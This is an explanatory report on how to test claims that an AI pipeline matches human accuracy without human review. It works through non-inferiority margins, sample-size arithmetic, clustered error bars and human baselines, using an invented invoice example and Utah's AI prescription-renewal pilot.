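# Evidence That an AI Pipeline Matches Human Accuracy on Real Workflows Without Human Review

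## What the claim says, and what changes when no one reviews the output

Large language models are AI systems that learn from text and can read documents, write, and operate other software. Companies build them into products that do whole office and professional tasks, such as answering customers, renewing prescriptions or paying bills. Some sellers claim that their software does the job as accurately as people, and some also claim that nobody needs to check the results. An organisation that accepts both claims can take its staff out of the process, after which a mistake directly affects a customer, a patient or a bank account.

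In short, the claim is that this pipeline performs at human level without human review. Most of the words in that claim need to be defined before anyone can test it.

### Pipeline and workflow

A pipeline is one or more language models together with the prompts, tools, code and checks that turn an input into a finished result. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) drew on 20 interviews with teams running such systems and a survey of 306 practitioners, and found that teams get reliability from the design of the whole system rather than from better algorithms. A score for the model alone is therefore weak evidence of a pipeline's accuracy. If the owner changes a prompt or drops a check, the old accuracy figure may no longer hold.

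A workflow is a job of several dependent steps that ends in a result someone acts on. Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, examined 6,003 public designs from n8n, a platform on which users connect language models to email, databases and other services. Only 23% of the designs ran in a straight line. One design they examined in detail tracks invoices. Software turns an uploaded invoice into text, a language model extracts the vendor and the amounts, and code then repairs the format, looks for duplicates and compares the result with existing records. Ambiguous cases go to a person. These checks mostly catch malformed, duplicate or inconsistent output and do not fully validate it against the original invoice, as Tang and colleagues point out, so a plausible but wrong amount can pass.

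A workflow is non-trivial when its steps depend on one another, its information may be missing or contradictory, someone has to use judgment, and the result has consequences. People can disagree about whether a given job qualifies. The company Doctronic has been running a pilot in Utah since the winter of 2025–26 in which an AI system handles prescription renewals. Doctronic's proposal, part of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), describes renewals as routine, repetitive administrative work. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected that every refill calls for reassessment and a clinical decision, because doses need adjusting and side effects or new drug interactions may have appeared.

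Doctronic's own list of steps supports the board's position. The system verifies the patient's identity, matches the name on a photographed label, and checks a prescription database for anything more recent. It then asks about the reason for the drug, its effect, side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests. Finally, it applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or refers the case to a physician. Along the way, it may have to handle contradictory information, such as a newer prescription at a different dose, and make judgments, such as whether a missing blood test should hold up a renewal.

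### An invented example

Suppose a company receives 10,000 supplier invoices a month (all figures in this example are invented). A pipeline reads each invoice, codes it (assigns the cost to an account) and approves it for payment. Clerks doing the same work get 97% of invoices right, meaning that the supplier, the amount, the account and the decision to pay are all correct.

At 97% accuracy, the clerks get 300 invoices a month wrong. The pipeline's seller might also report 97%, but measured separately on reading, coding and approving. If errors in the three steps are independent and no step repairs an earlier one, the share of invoices with all three steps right is 0.97 × 0.97 × 0.97, or about 91%, which leaves about 870 wrong each month. To match the clerks on whole invoices, the pipeline would need about 99% accuracy on each step.

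### Five things left open

An accuracy claim should specify which cases it covers. A test on clean electronic invoices from regular suppliers gives little information about scans, credit notes or foreign currencies. Doctronic's proposal for renewing long-standing prescriptions relies on evidence from a different task, urgent care. It concludes that the AI can achieve "comparable clinical decision-making to human providers" from a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth encounters, in which the AI's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases and its treatment plan aligned in 99.2%. In the pilot itself, reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. The 99.2% and 91% figures measure different things, so the lower one does not show a decline, but the renewal figure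 could not have been predicted from the urgent-care study.

That 91% also leaves out the 28% of cases that the AI passed to a physician. Handing doubtful cases to a person, known as escalation, is sensible, but it narrows the claim. If the invoice pipeline escalates 2,000 invoices and decides 8,000, "human level" can refer only to the 8,000. A fair comparison would measure clerks on those same invoices. These are probably the easier ones, so the clerks would probably beat their usual 97%.

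"Human level" also depends on who the people are and the conditions they work under. The 97% comes from experienced clerks working at an ordinary pace; a temp in the first week, or two clerks checking each other, would score differently. *HUME* (2025) compared human annotators with 13 embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can compare meanings. The annotators ranked fourth overall, so a model could match them and still score below three others. Test conditions can favor either side. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that human participants may get instructions and practice trials while models get neither, and also warns against holding models to standards that people would not meet.

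The claim also depends on what counts as correct. Evaluations commonly use agreement with a person as a proxy, but the person may be wrong. When experts reviewed the urgent-care cases in which Doctronic's diagnosis differed from the clinician's, they judged the AI superior in 36.1%. Agreement is an even weaker proxy when people disagree among themselves. *HUME* found that models' apparently superhuman scores often came from datasets with low agreement between annotators, and may reflect quirks of the data instead of ability.

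The Utah figures also depend on what counts as appropriate. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the 91% becomes 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate whenever either of two physicians accepts it. The second physician reviewed only cases in which the first had wanted more information, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has started an independent review.

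A test can rule out a gap in accuracy larger than some limit, but it can't show that two accuracy rates are exactly equal. That limit, the non-inferiority margin, is the largest shortfall against people that would still count as equal. With a margin of one percentage point, the invoice pipeline could be right 96% of the time and still count as equal to the clerks. It would then get 400 invoices wrong a month, 100 more than they do. Whether this is acceptable is a business decision, and the company should make it before the test. Doctronic's proposal lists the measures for the pilot, including the approval rate and the rate of agreement with physicians, but sets no pass mark for them, so 91% is neither a pass nor a fail.

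Last, two systems can make the same number of errors but do very different amounts of harm. Severity is how much harm an error does if nobody catches it. The clerks' 300 mistakes might nearly all be costs in the wrong account, which an accountant moves at the end of the month. The pipeline's 300 might include a large payment on a forged invoice. Both score 97%. Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, argue that developers' claims of expert-level performance rest mainly on average benchmark scores, which measure how often a model succeeds but not how far wrong it goes when it fails. Utah does collect some data on severity. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, Doctronic rated the disagreements between its system and the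 clinicians by medical risk, and rated none above "minor-to-moderate". Doctronic was rating its own system, but the ratings give information about the safety of unattended renewals that an agreement rate alone does not.

### What a reviewer changes

Human review means that a person checks each output and can correct or stop it before it takes effect. Without review, errors take effect uncorrected, so a mistaken payment, for example, leaves the account.

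Suppose the invoice pipeline is only 90% accurate, so it gets 1,000 invoices a month wrong. If a clerk reviews every invoice, catches nine errors in ten and introduces no new ones, 100 wrong invoices remain. That is 99% accuracy, which is better than the clerks manage alone. Without the reviewer, all 1,000 errors go uncorrected, more than three times as many as the clerks make. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that a system that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. For this reason, the paper calls for reliability requirements to rise with autonomy.

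The assumption that a reviewer catches nine errors in ten is generous if the clerk has 10,000 invoices to check. "Human in the loop" often describes something weaker than that kind of review. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the positions a person may occupy: setting the goal, approving a plan, confirming a transaction, monitoring, intervening, inspecting the final product, or investigating an incident. Someone who approves the plan "pay this week's invoices" has no chance to notice one wrong account number. If the request for approval comes only after an irreversible action, the person has been notified but has no control. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators measure what overseers detect, how long they take and whether they recover the situation, rather than only confirm that an approval button exists.

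By this standard, the Utah plan includes human review only in its first phase. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision afterwards, when the patient may already be taking the medicine (Fierce Healthcare instead describes this phase as a 10% sample). After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Retrospective checks and samples are good ways to learn the error rate, but they do not stop individual errors. A pharmacist can still refer a renewal back to a physician.

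Small design choices determine whether a person reviews a pipeline's output before it takes effect. Tang and colleagues contrast a workflow that saves a reply as a draft with one that sends it, though the model and its words may be identical in both. In their n8n collection, 2.78% of designs required human approval between the language model and an outside action such as sending a message. In 26.52%, the output could reach such an action without passing through a person or any automatic control, and in another 41.80% it passed only through automatic logic. These are public templates, many of them probably demonstrations, so the figures describe how people design workflows, not how companies run them.

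### Three claims that people confuse

"The AI alone equals people", "the AI with a reviewer equals people" and "the AI saves time" are separate claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another. For example, Doctronic's AI prescribing pilot in Utah was still in phase one after seven months, and in that phase a licensed practitioner has to authorise every request. Yet Fortune (2026) reported in January 2026 that the AI was prescribing medication with "no doctor required", and a Doctronic co-founder called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*.

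A reviewed pilot can still produce evidence about the AI alone if it records the AI's decisions before anyone corrects them. The 91% agreement rate is evidence of this kind. The absence of serious safety incidents in the pilot's first three months supports only the claim about the AI with a reviewer, because physicians checked the AI's decisions before they reached patients.

The 90% invoice pipeline might finish in an hour what takes the clerks a month and still be far less accurate than they are. If somebody must then check every invoice, much of the time saved may be lost. On GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, review time removed most of the speed gain. The temptation to drop the reviewer is strongest in such cases, because the reviewer accounts for the remaining cost.

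Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the claim:

- The number of test cases determines how small a shortfall a study can rule out.
- Measurements of people doing the same work establish what "human level" is, and for whom.
- Benchmarks of professional work compare AI output with that of experts on a fixed set of tasks.
- Studies of grading test whether "correct" means what the buyer thinks it means.
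- Comparisons between test inputs and those met in use show which cases a result covers.
- Repeated runs and reworded inputs test whether a pipeline that succeeded once will succeed again.
- Error analysis addresses how much harm the failures do and whether anyone would notice them.
- Trials and live use can test the words "without human review", but only if the outputs take effect uncorrected.

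## How many test cases the claim requires

Suppose that clerks process 100 of the company's invoices and get 97 right, while the pipeline processes another 100 and gets 93 right. A standard significance test finds no significant difference, because chance could easily produce a gap of four in samples this small, but that doesn't show that they are equally accurate. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from the pipeline being two percentage points more accurate than the clerks to ten points less accurate. If it were ten points less accurate, it would get about 1,300 invoices a month wrong, compared with the clerks' 300.

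*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (2018), a well-known claim of human-level performance, defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of machine and human translations. Graham, Haddow and Koehn reexamined the data in *Translationese in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2019). The original evaluation reported at least 1,827 human judgments per system, but these covered only 181 distinct sentences because graders had scored the same translations repeatedly. For 89 of those sentences, the Chinese text was itself a translation from English, which tends to make machine translation easier. On the 92 sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations averaged 67.1 and the best machine system's averaged 64.8.

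Ninety-two sentences are too few to settle whether that gap is real. A test's power is its chance of detecting a difference that exists, and Graham and colleagues point out that low power can produce false claims of parity. Smaller studies have less power, so they favor an evaluator who hopes to find parity.

### Testing for non-inferiority

Drug regulators have long dealt with the same problem, since a new drug is often meant to match an old one rather than beat it. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) describes the usual method. Investigators fix the non-inferiority margin before they see any data. After the trial, they calculate the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the treatments and conclude non-inferiority only if the whole interval lies on the acceptable side of the margin. A new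 treatment that is worse by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing.

This puts the burden of proof on the pipeline. A small sample gives a wide interval, which crosses the margin, so the pipeline fails. In the test on 100 invoices each, it would fail even with a nine-point margin. Suppose instead that the clerks and the pipeline process 5,000 invoices each and score 97.0% and 96.8%. The interval for the pipeline's shortfall then runs from about −0.5 to 0.9 points, so the pipeline passes with a one-point margin.

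With very large samples, a pipeline can be significantly worse than people and still non-inferior. If the clerks score 97.0% and the pipeline 96.6% on 50,000 invoices each, the pipeline's shortfall lies between about 0.2 and 0.6 points. The pipeline is almost certainly less accurate than the clerks, but the difference is smaller than the margin the company said mattered.

Careless work makes it easier for a pipeline to pass a non-inferiority test, but harder to prove that it is better than people. EMA warns that even unsystematic flaws in a trial can make two treatments look more alike than they are. For example, if graders mark one result in ten wrongly at random, a true gap of three points shrinks to 2.4 in the recorded scores.

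### Choosing the margin

A generous margin makes the test easy to pass. EMA wants investigators to justify the margin by what a loss of that size would mean for patients. If no trial of feasible size could rule out a loss that matters, EMA's draft guidance is that investigators should admit this rather than pick an "arbitrary achievable margin". For an invoice pipeline, the equivalent justification would be a calculation of what each additional wrong payment costs.

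Sources disagree on whether savings elsewhere can justify a wider margin. *Reporting of Noninferiority Margins on ClinicalTrials.gov* (Reinaud, Mavoungou and colleagues, 2025) describes the margin as the loss of effectiveness that is acceptable in return for benefits such as lower cost. EMA is stricter. It accepts that a proven advantage may outweigh a modest loss when regulators assess the results, but it does not let investigators widen the margin beforehand because they assume there will be an advantage. The stricter rule suits AI pipelines well because the people who predict the savings are often selling or sponsoring the software.

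Margins vary widely in practice. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) compares its own margin with those of several drug trials, including CAP-IT, a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. CAP-IT allowed a shortfall of eight percentage points and passed easily, with a difference of 0.1 points and a 90% interval from −3.8 to 3.9. Under the same margin, the invoice pipeline could make 1,100 errors a month and still count as equal to clerks who make 300, so precedent from medicine doesn't justify a margin by itself.

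*CrownGen* (2025) is a better example to follow. In 26 cases, it compared dental crowns designed with AI assistance to crowns that experts designed by hand. Before the analysis, the researchers set a margin of 0.10 on a scale from 1 to 3, or 5% of the scale, and explained that dental trials commonly allow 10 to 15 points. However, because a person worked with the AI, the comparison would not support a claim about AI alone.

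*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of AI decision models, registered a two-point margin in advance and advises a smaller one where a wrong action is much worse than a review. It also says that two points is the smallest margin its paired comparisons could show. That comes close to choosing a margin because it is achievable, which EMA rejects, but giving the reason at least lets readers judge whether two points is good enough.

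A margin in percentage points can also turn out too loose if the clerks make fewer errors than expected. If their error rate is 3%, a one-point margin allows the pipeline a third more errors than the clerks make. If their error rate is only 0.5%, the same margin allows three times as many errors as the clerks make. *Assessment of Noninferiority Margins in Cardiovascular Medicine Trials* examines this problem in heart medicine, where trials often record fewer heart attacks or deaths than their planners expected. A company can guard against it by also limiting the ratio of the two error rates.

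The easiest way to abuse a margin is to choose it after seeing the result. Reinaud and colleagues checked 327 non-inferiority trials registered in 2022 and 2023 and found that only 9.2% stated the margin at registration. In an older sample, 41% of 208 publications justified the margin they used. *A review of UK publicly funded non-inferiority trials* found a justification in 54% of 114 trials and none in 21%, and the rest had too little documentation to tell. These figures show that investigators had room to change the margin more than they show that anyone did, since the few trials in the older sample that stated a margin both at registration and in print gave the same one. These reporting gaps exist even though clinical trials have regulators, public registries and decades of guidance. A software company that tests its own product usually has none of these, and Doctronic's Utah proposal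 set no pass mark.

Repeated attempts also raise the chance that an inadequate pipeline passes. Suppose a company tests ten versions of a pipeline, each on fresh invoices, and all ten are exactly one point less accurate than the clerks. With a one-point margin, each version has a 2.5% chance of passing, so the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. A report on only a version that passed would look like sound evidence.

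### How many invoices

The margin largely determines the size of the test. When people and the pipeline work on separate samples, the number of cases that each needs is approximately

n = (z_a + z_b)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / d²

Here p1 and p2 are the error rates of the clerks and the pipeline, and d is the margin. The value of z_a depends on the risk of a false pass the company accepts, and is 1.96 for a one-sided 2.5% risk. The value of z_b depends on power, the chance that a pipeline whose true error rate equals the clerks' passes, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

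If the clerks and the pipeline both have a 3% error rate and the margin is one percentage point, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0582 / 0.0001, or about 4,570 invoices for each. A two-point margin requires about 1,140 for each. Halving the margin quadruples the number of invoices because the formula divides by the square of the margin.

Even then, one truly equal pipeline in five fails the test by chance. Raising the power to 90% takes about 6,100 invoices each. The calculation also assumes that the pipeline is equal to the clerks. If its true error rate is 3.5%, it is only half a point from the limit, and the company needs nearly 20,000 invoices each to have an 80% chance of showing that the shortfall is under one point. If the pipeline is better than the clerks, with 2% errors, about 960 each are enough.

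The company needs fewer invoices if it gives the clerks and the pipeline the same ones, provided the clerks don't see the pipeline's answers. Only invoices that exactly one of them gets right help show which is more accurate. When the true error rates are equal, the bracket in the formula becomes the share of these invoices. Suppose half of each side's errors fall on the same difficult invoices. Then both fail on 1.5% of invoices, the clerks alone fail on another 1.5%, and the pipeline alone fails on a further 1.5%. They therefore disagree on 3% of invoices, and the requirement drops to about 2,350 invoices in total.

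| Margin | Separate invoices, for each side | Same invoices for both, half the errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1,140 | 590 |
| 1 point | 4,570 | 2,350 |
| 0.5 points | 18,270 | 9,420 |

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this kind of gain a "free" reduction in variance and recommends paired comparison wherever evaluators can use it. If the pipeline's errors and the humans' errors overlap no more than chance would produce, the number of invoices stays near 4,570, but both can be tested on the same set.

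Few tests of professional work come near these sizes, in large part because of cost. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, note that specialised benchmarks often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. They cite CUAD, 510 contracts that law students and experienced attorneys labeled at an estimated cost of $2 million. Invoices are cheaper to check than contracts, and a company that receives 10,000 a month has plenty to test on.

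Tuning the pipeline also uses up test cases. *Best Practice*, 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to adjust prompts and settings on separate data from the data behind their reported results. The network is a group of governments that includes the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. As a starting point, the guidance suggests keeping 20–30% of the items for the final test. A company with 5,000 checked invoices would have 1,000 to 1,500 left, which is about enough for a two-point margin but far too few for a one-point margin. The guidance calls the percentages a rule of thumb, and a company with many more invoices can tune on a smaller share.

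### Errors too rare to show up

A test may turn up no severe errors, such as a large payment to a fraudster. The usual formula for a confidence interval then fails because it calculates the width from the observed errors. With 100 invoices and no errors, it gives an error rate of zero, plus or minus zero. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives that still work in such cases, including the Wilson interval. If all 100 invoices are correct, the Wilson interval has a lower bound of 96.3% accuracy, which is below the clerks' 97%.

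To show with 95% confidence that the severe-error rate is below 0.1%, a company needs about 3,000 independent cases with no severe errors. If the true rate were p, the chance of seeing no severe errors in n independent cases would be (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, the company needs enough cases to bring that chance down to 5%, which gives n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, n is about 3/p. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

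One severe error raises the requirement to about 4,700 cases, and two raise it to about 6,300. If the first 250 renewals in the Utah prescription pilot contained no severe errors, the true rate of severe errors could still be as high as 1.2%.

A limit of 0.1% may also be too loose, since at 10,000 invoices a month it allows ten severe errors every month. Supporting a limit of one a month takes 30,000 cases without a severe error, which is three months of the company's entire volume. Comparing the pipeline with people takes even more cases. If clerks make severe errors on 0.1% of invoices, showing that the pipeline's rate is no more than 0.1 percentage points higher takes nearly 16,000 invoices each for the pipeline and the clerks. For rare and serious errors, a company will often do better to set an absolute limit than to try to prove that the pipeline matches its staff.

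### When cases resemble one another

These numbers apply only if the cases are independent, and often they are not. If a pipeline misreads the layout of one supplier's invoices, it will probably misread the next invoice from that supplier too, and the second error adds little information. Statisticians call such a group of related cases a cluster.

The information lost to clustering depends on the number of cases per cluster, m, and on how similar results within a cluster are, ρ, which runs from 0 for no similarity to 1 for identical results. Clustering multiplies the variance of the score by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is called the design effect. Suppose the company tests 100 invoices from each of 46 suppliers, 4,600 in all, and ρ is only 0.05. The design effect is 5.95, so the test provides as much information as about 770 independent invoices. Testing ten invoices from each of 460 suppliers would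 provide as much information as about 3,200.

Qiu (2026) measured the effect on real AI results in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems made by changing the details in a smaller number of templates. A model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from one draw of 100 problems to the next when the problems came from 100 templates, and by 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, the usual 95% confidence interval contained the true score only 51% of the time.

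Resemblance between tasks was much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repairs from 12 code projects. Even so, 40 tasks from two projects gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks drawn at random. The loss of precision can therefore be severe or modest, and a company has to estimate it from its own data. Qiu found that earlier results can be used to do this, and that on SWE-bench, results from three previous systems were enough to predict the loss for a typical new one.

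Repeated runs of the same cases also form clusters. Running a pipeline 50 times on 20 invoices produces 1,000 results, but from only 20 invoices. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly across questions from 0 to 100%. Answering each question twice instead of once cuts the variance of the score by a third, and answering it four times cuts the variance by half. No number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Similarly, if accountants and a pipeline are compared on a handful of tasks, repeating those tasks doesn't reduce the variance that comes from the choice of tasks.

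To correct the error bars, Miller recommends the clustered standard error. The standard error measures how far a score is likely to fall from the true value by chance, and the 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. The clustered version is

clustered SE = √(SE² + C/n²)

where SE is the ordinary standard error and n the number of cases. To find C, take every ordered pair of different cases from the same cluster, multiply the amounts by which their two scores differ from the average score, and add up the products. If cases in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, most products are positive and the error bar widens. If they are unrelated, the products roughly cancel. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points and the ordinary one 0.44.

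*GYROval* (2026) cites a standard minimum of about 50 clusters for the correction, and reports that with 11 to 20, a test designed to have a 5% false-alarm rate actually has one of 8–12%. The correction can't work with a single cluster, because it relies on differences between clusters. When Qiu drew 40 SWE-bench tasks from one project and resampled whole projects to estimate the uncertainty, the intervals never contained the true score. Similarly, a seller that has tested its pipeline at only one client has no data on how much accuracy differs between clients.

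Whether an accuracy estimate for invoices needs a correction for suppliers depends on what the seller is claiming. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's *New Report*, which summarises its February 2026 guidance, separates accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Claims about the wider population need wider error bars. *GYROval* notes that the sampling method also matters. A company that draws invoices at random from everything it receives can estimate accuracy on its current mix without the correction. It needs the correction if it picks a few suppliers and tests their invoices, or if it wants to predict accuracy at another company.

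The same problem affects the rule of three. If a company finds no severe errors in 3,000 invoices from 30 suppliers, but each supplier's layout either always causes a severe error or never does, then the company has tested only 30 layouts. Up to about 10% of other layouts could still cause severe errors.

Advice on error bars has become more specific since 2024. Miller asks evaluators to report the number of questions and clusters beside each score, analyse differences question by question, and calculate beforehand whether the test is large enough. Bowyer and colleagues object to Miller's reliance on formulas that work only for large samples. In their simulations with 100 independent questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, and smaller tests did worse. They prefer Wilson or Bayesian intervals for small tests, and for small clustered tests they found that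 only a Bayesian model of the clusters gave reliable intervals. The disagreement matters less for larger tests, and Miller's own example requires about 1,000 questions to detect a three-point difference. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science also recommends calculating the sample size, running several trials per item and stating the uncertainty of every result. Free software such as *evalci* (2026) does much of the arithmetic, so difficulty is no longer a good reason to omit error bars.

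### Accuracy over many steps

Some sellers avoid large tests of whole workflows by testing each step separately. If errors are independent and nothing corrects them, as in the three-step invoice example, twelve steps that are each right 99% of the time will all be right in only 88.6% of cases (0.99¹²). To match the clerks' 97%, each step would need to be right about 99.75% of the time.

The figure of 88.6% is too low when errors fall on the same cases. If 1% of invoices are illegible and every step fails on exactly those, the other 99% come out right. It is also too low when later checks catch mistakes. If they fix half of all errors, about 94% of invoices end up correct. And some errors don't affect the result, such as a misread telephone number on an invoice that the company pays by bank transfer.

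Dependence between errors can't lower accuracy much below 88.6%. If twelve steps each fail on 1% of invoices, at most 12% of invoices contain an error, even if no invoice has two, so at least 88% come out right. The bigger risk is that the steps are less than 99% accurate when they run together. A seller may have tested each step on clean input, but in use each step receives the previous step's output. The reading step might shorten "repair of leased vehicle" to "vehicle", which a grader could accept as correct, but the coding step would then have to guess between a repair and a purchase. If the first step is right 99% of the time and such problems lower the other eleven to 98%, only 79% of invoices come out right. Retries and detours can also add steps that the seller did not count, and with twenty steps at 99% each, 82% of invoices come out right.

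Clerks also make errors at several steps, and their 97% accuracy already reflects those errors, so the fair comparison is between the pipeline's finished invoices and the clerks'. Testing 4,570 invoices through twelve steps yields almost 55,000 step results, but the sample size for the claim is still 4,570 because the twelve results for each invoice form a cluster.

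## Measuring how accurately people do the same work

The calculations so far treat the clerks' 97% accuracy as known. A real company may not have such a figure, because getting one means checking a sample of its staff's work against independently established answers. The result is a human baseline, the measured performance of specified people on the same tasks under specified conditions. Any error in the baseline distorts the comparison. Suppose the clerks really get 98.5% of invoices right, but a hurried test puts them at 97%. A pipeline that gets 96.5% right would seem half a point behind and may pass a test that allows a one-point margin, although it is actually two points behind.

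Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, reviewed 115 human baselines from evaluations of AI models. They concluded that the usual methods are neither rigorous enough nor well enough documented to measure differences between people and AI reliably, although developers often use such baselines to claim "super-human" performance. They also wrote a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting a baseline. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, cite that review for several common faults: researchers test few people or whoever is easy to recruit, give people and models different sets of questions, and leave out the uncertainty of the human score.

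### Who the people are and how they work

*ABC-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks that matter for biosecurity, gives a good description of its human experts. They had a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. They also had at least a year of molecular biology or cloning work and two years of Python programming, and the researchers checked their résumés. Each expert had up to five hours per task, earned $200 for each one finished, and could not use AI. To enforce the ban on AI, the researchers took screenshots during the work and compared the submissions with AI models' answers.

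*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) instead used 424 fact checkers recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They earned £15 an hour, spent about three minutes on each item, and could consult AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively. Both studies report "human" performance, but a fact checker with three minutes and AI tools is not comparable to a biologist with five hours. A buyer needs these details to judge whether the people tested resemble the staff the pipeline would replace.

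*Think Fast* (2026) recruited participants through its researchers' own professional networks, and they solved 495 of 733 problems (67.5%). The records do not show how many different people took part. The researchers wanted the data to estimate how long the problems take people, but a success rate from people recruited this way could not represent any profession.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education as the human baseline. This makes sense for measuring general abilities but not for invoices, because many adults have never seen a credit note and the company wants to know how the pipeline compares with clerks.

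A baseline also needs enough people, however many cases they work through. One clerk's invoices form a cluster, just as one supplier's do. If two clerks process 5,000 invoices, the company gets a precise estimate of their accuracy but a poor estimate for clerks in general. The first estimate may be all the company needs if those two are its whole accounts department. A seller who advertises "human accuracy" to hundreds of customers needs to measure many more clerks.

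People also do worse when they have poor tools or no reason to try. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, therefore asks developers to describe participants' tools and incentives and the time they spent. In those tests, a human baseline that is too low makes a model look more dangerous than it is, so the developer has a reason to correct it. A company selling an invoice pipeline has a reason to leave the baseline low, because that makes its product look better.

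Whether people and the pipeline should work under identical conditions depends on the claim being tested. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends giving both the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools, which is right for comparing abilities. If the claim is that the pipeline can replace the clerks, the clerks should be tested working as they ordinarily do. At work they can phone the supplier, ask the colleague who ordered the goods, or remember that this supplier always forgets the discount, and a test that prevents all of this does not measure the accuracy the company now gets. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgment in planning AI experiments, partly allows for this by paying each expert to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting.

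Ordinary work increasingly includes AI. *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 140 questions about research projects, whose answers were scattered across chat messages, documents and code. Three researchers answered the same questions as a human baseline and could use AI tools such as Claude Code. They averaged 84.5%, while the best agent, running Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 80.25%. The 95% interval for the human score was 77% to 92%, so three people were too few to show that people still beat that agent. The three researchers clearly beat most of the other agents, which scored below 66%.

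A baseline of people working with AI is harder for a pipeline to match than one of people working without it. It is the right baseline if people already use AI for the work and the question is whether to remove the staff. But it is a poor measure of how accurate people are without AI, so a report that labels it simply "human" will mislead readers who assume it measures unaided accuracy.

### Average, best or checked

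The way researchers combine people's scores can reverse the conclusion about whether an AI matches them. In 2025 the research organisation Epoch AI held a competition at MIT to find a human baseline for FrontierMath, its benchmark of very hard mathematics questions. About forty strong mathematics students and specialists formed eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours to answer 23 questions, with access to the internet but not to generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the questions, and the teams pooled together solved about 35%, counting every question that at least one team got right. OpenAI's o4-mini, then a leading model, solved 22%, which is slightly above the teams' average but well below their pooled score.

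The average understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four of the advanced fields. The pooled figure favors people, because it gives them eight attempts at each question and the model only one. Epoch AI estimated human performance on the competition questions at 20–30%, between the two figures. The model solved 5 of 23 questions, and with so small a test the 95% Wilson interval runs from 10% to 42%, which includes both baselines.

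The competition had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark, so Epoch AI also tried reweighting the results by difficulty. This raised the human figures to about 30% for the average team and 52% for the pooled teams. But the same adjustment predicted about 37% for o4-mini, which scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubted the method. A human baseline measured on one set of questions may not apply to another, even within the same benchmark.

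Pooling can describe a real process if someone chooses between the answers. In the invoice example, suppose two clerks each get 97% right, and half of each clerk's errors are on invoices the other also gets wrong. Both are then wrong on 1.5% of invoices, and at least one is right on the other 98.5%. The company achieves 98.5% only if a third person picks the right answer every time the two disagree. If it already works this way, its human level is close to 98.5%, and a pipeline that matches a single clerk would be less accurate than the current process.

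Taking the best result has a similar problem. The best result improves as more people try, so a "best human" score means little without the number of people who tried. If each expert independently has a 60% chance of success, at least one of two succeeds 84% of the time, and at least one of five succeeds 99% of the time. *TasteVal* uses the best attempt on each task as its expert baseline, with at least two experts per task.

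*AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build and improve AI agents, reports the results of both its human participants. The AI trailed the stronger human attempt on most tasks, but neither side was consistently ahead. *AgentDS Technical Report* (2026) ranks AI against 29 teams in a data science competition. GPT-5.5, prompted directly, came 11th. The rank shows both that it beat most of the teams and that the best teams were well ahead of it, whereas a single human average would have hidden one of these facts.

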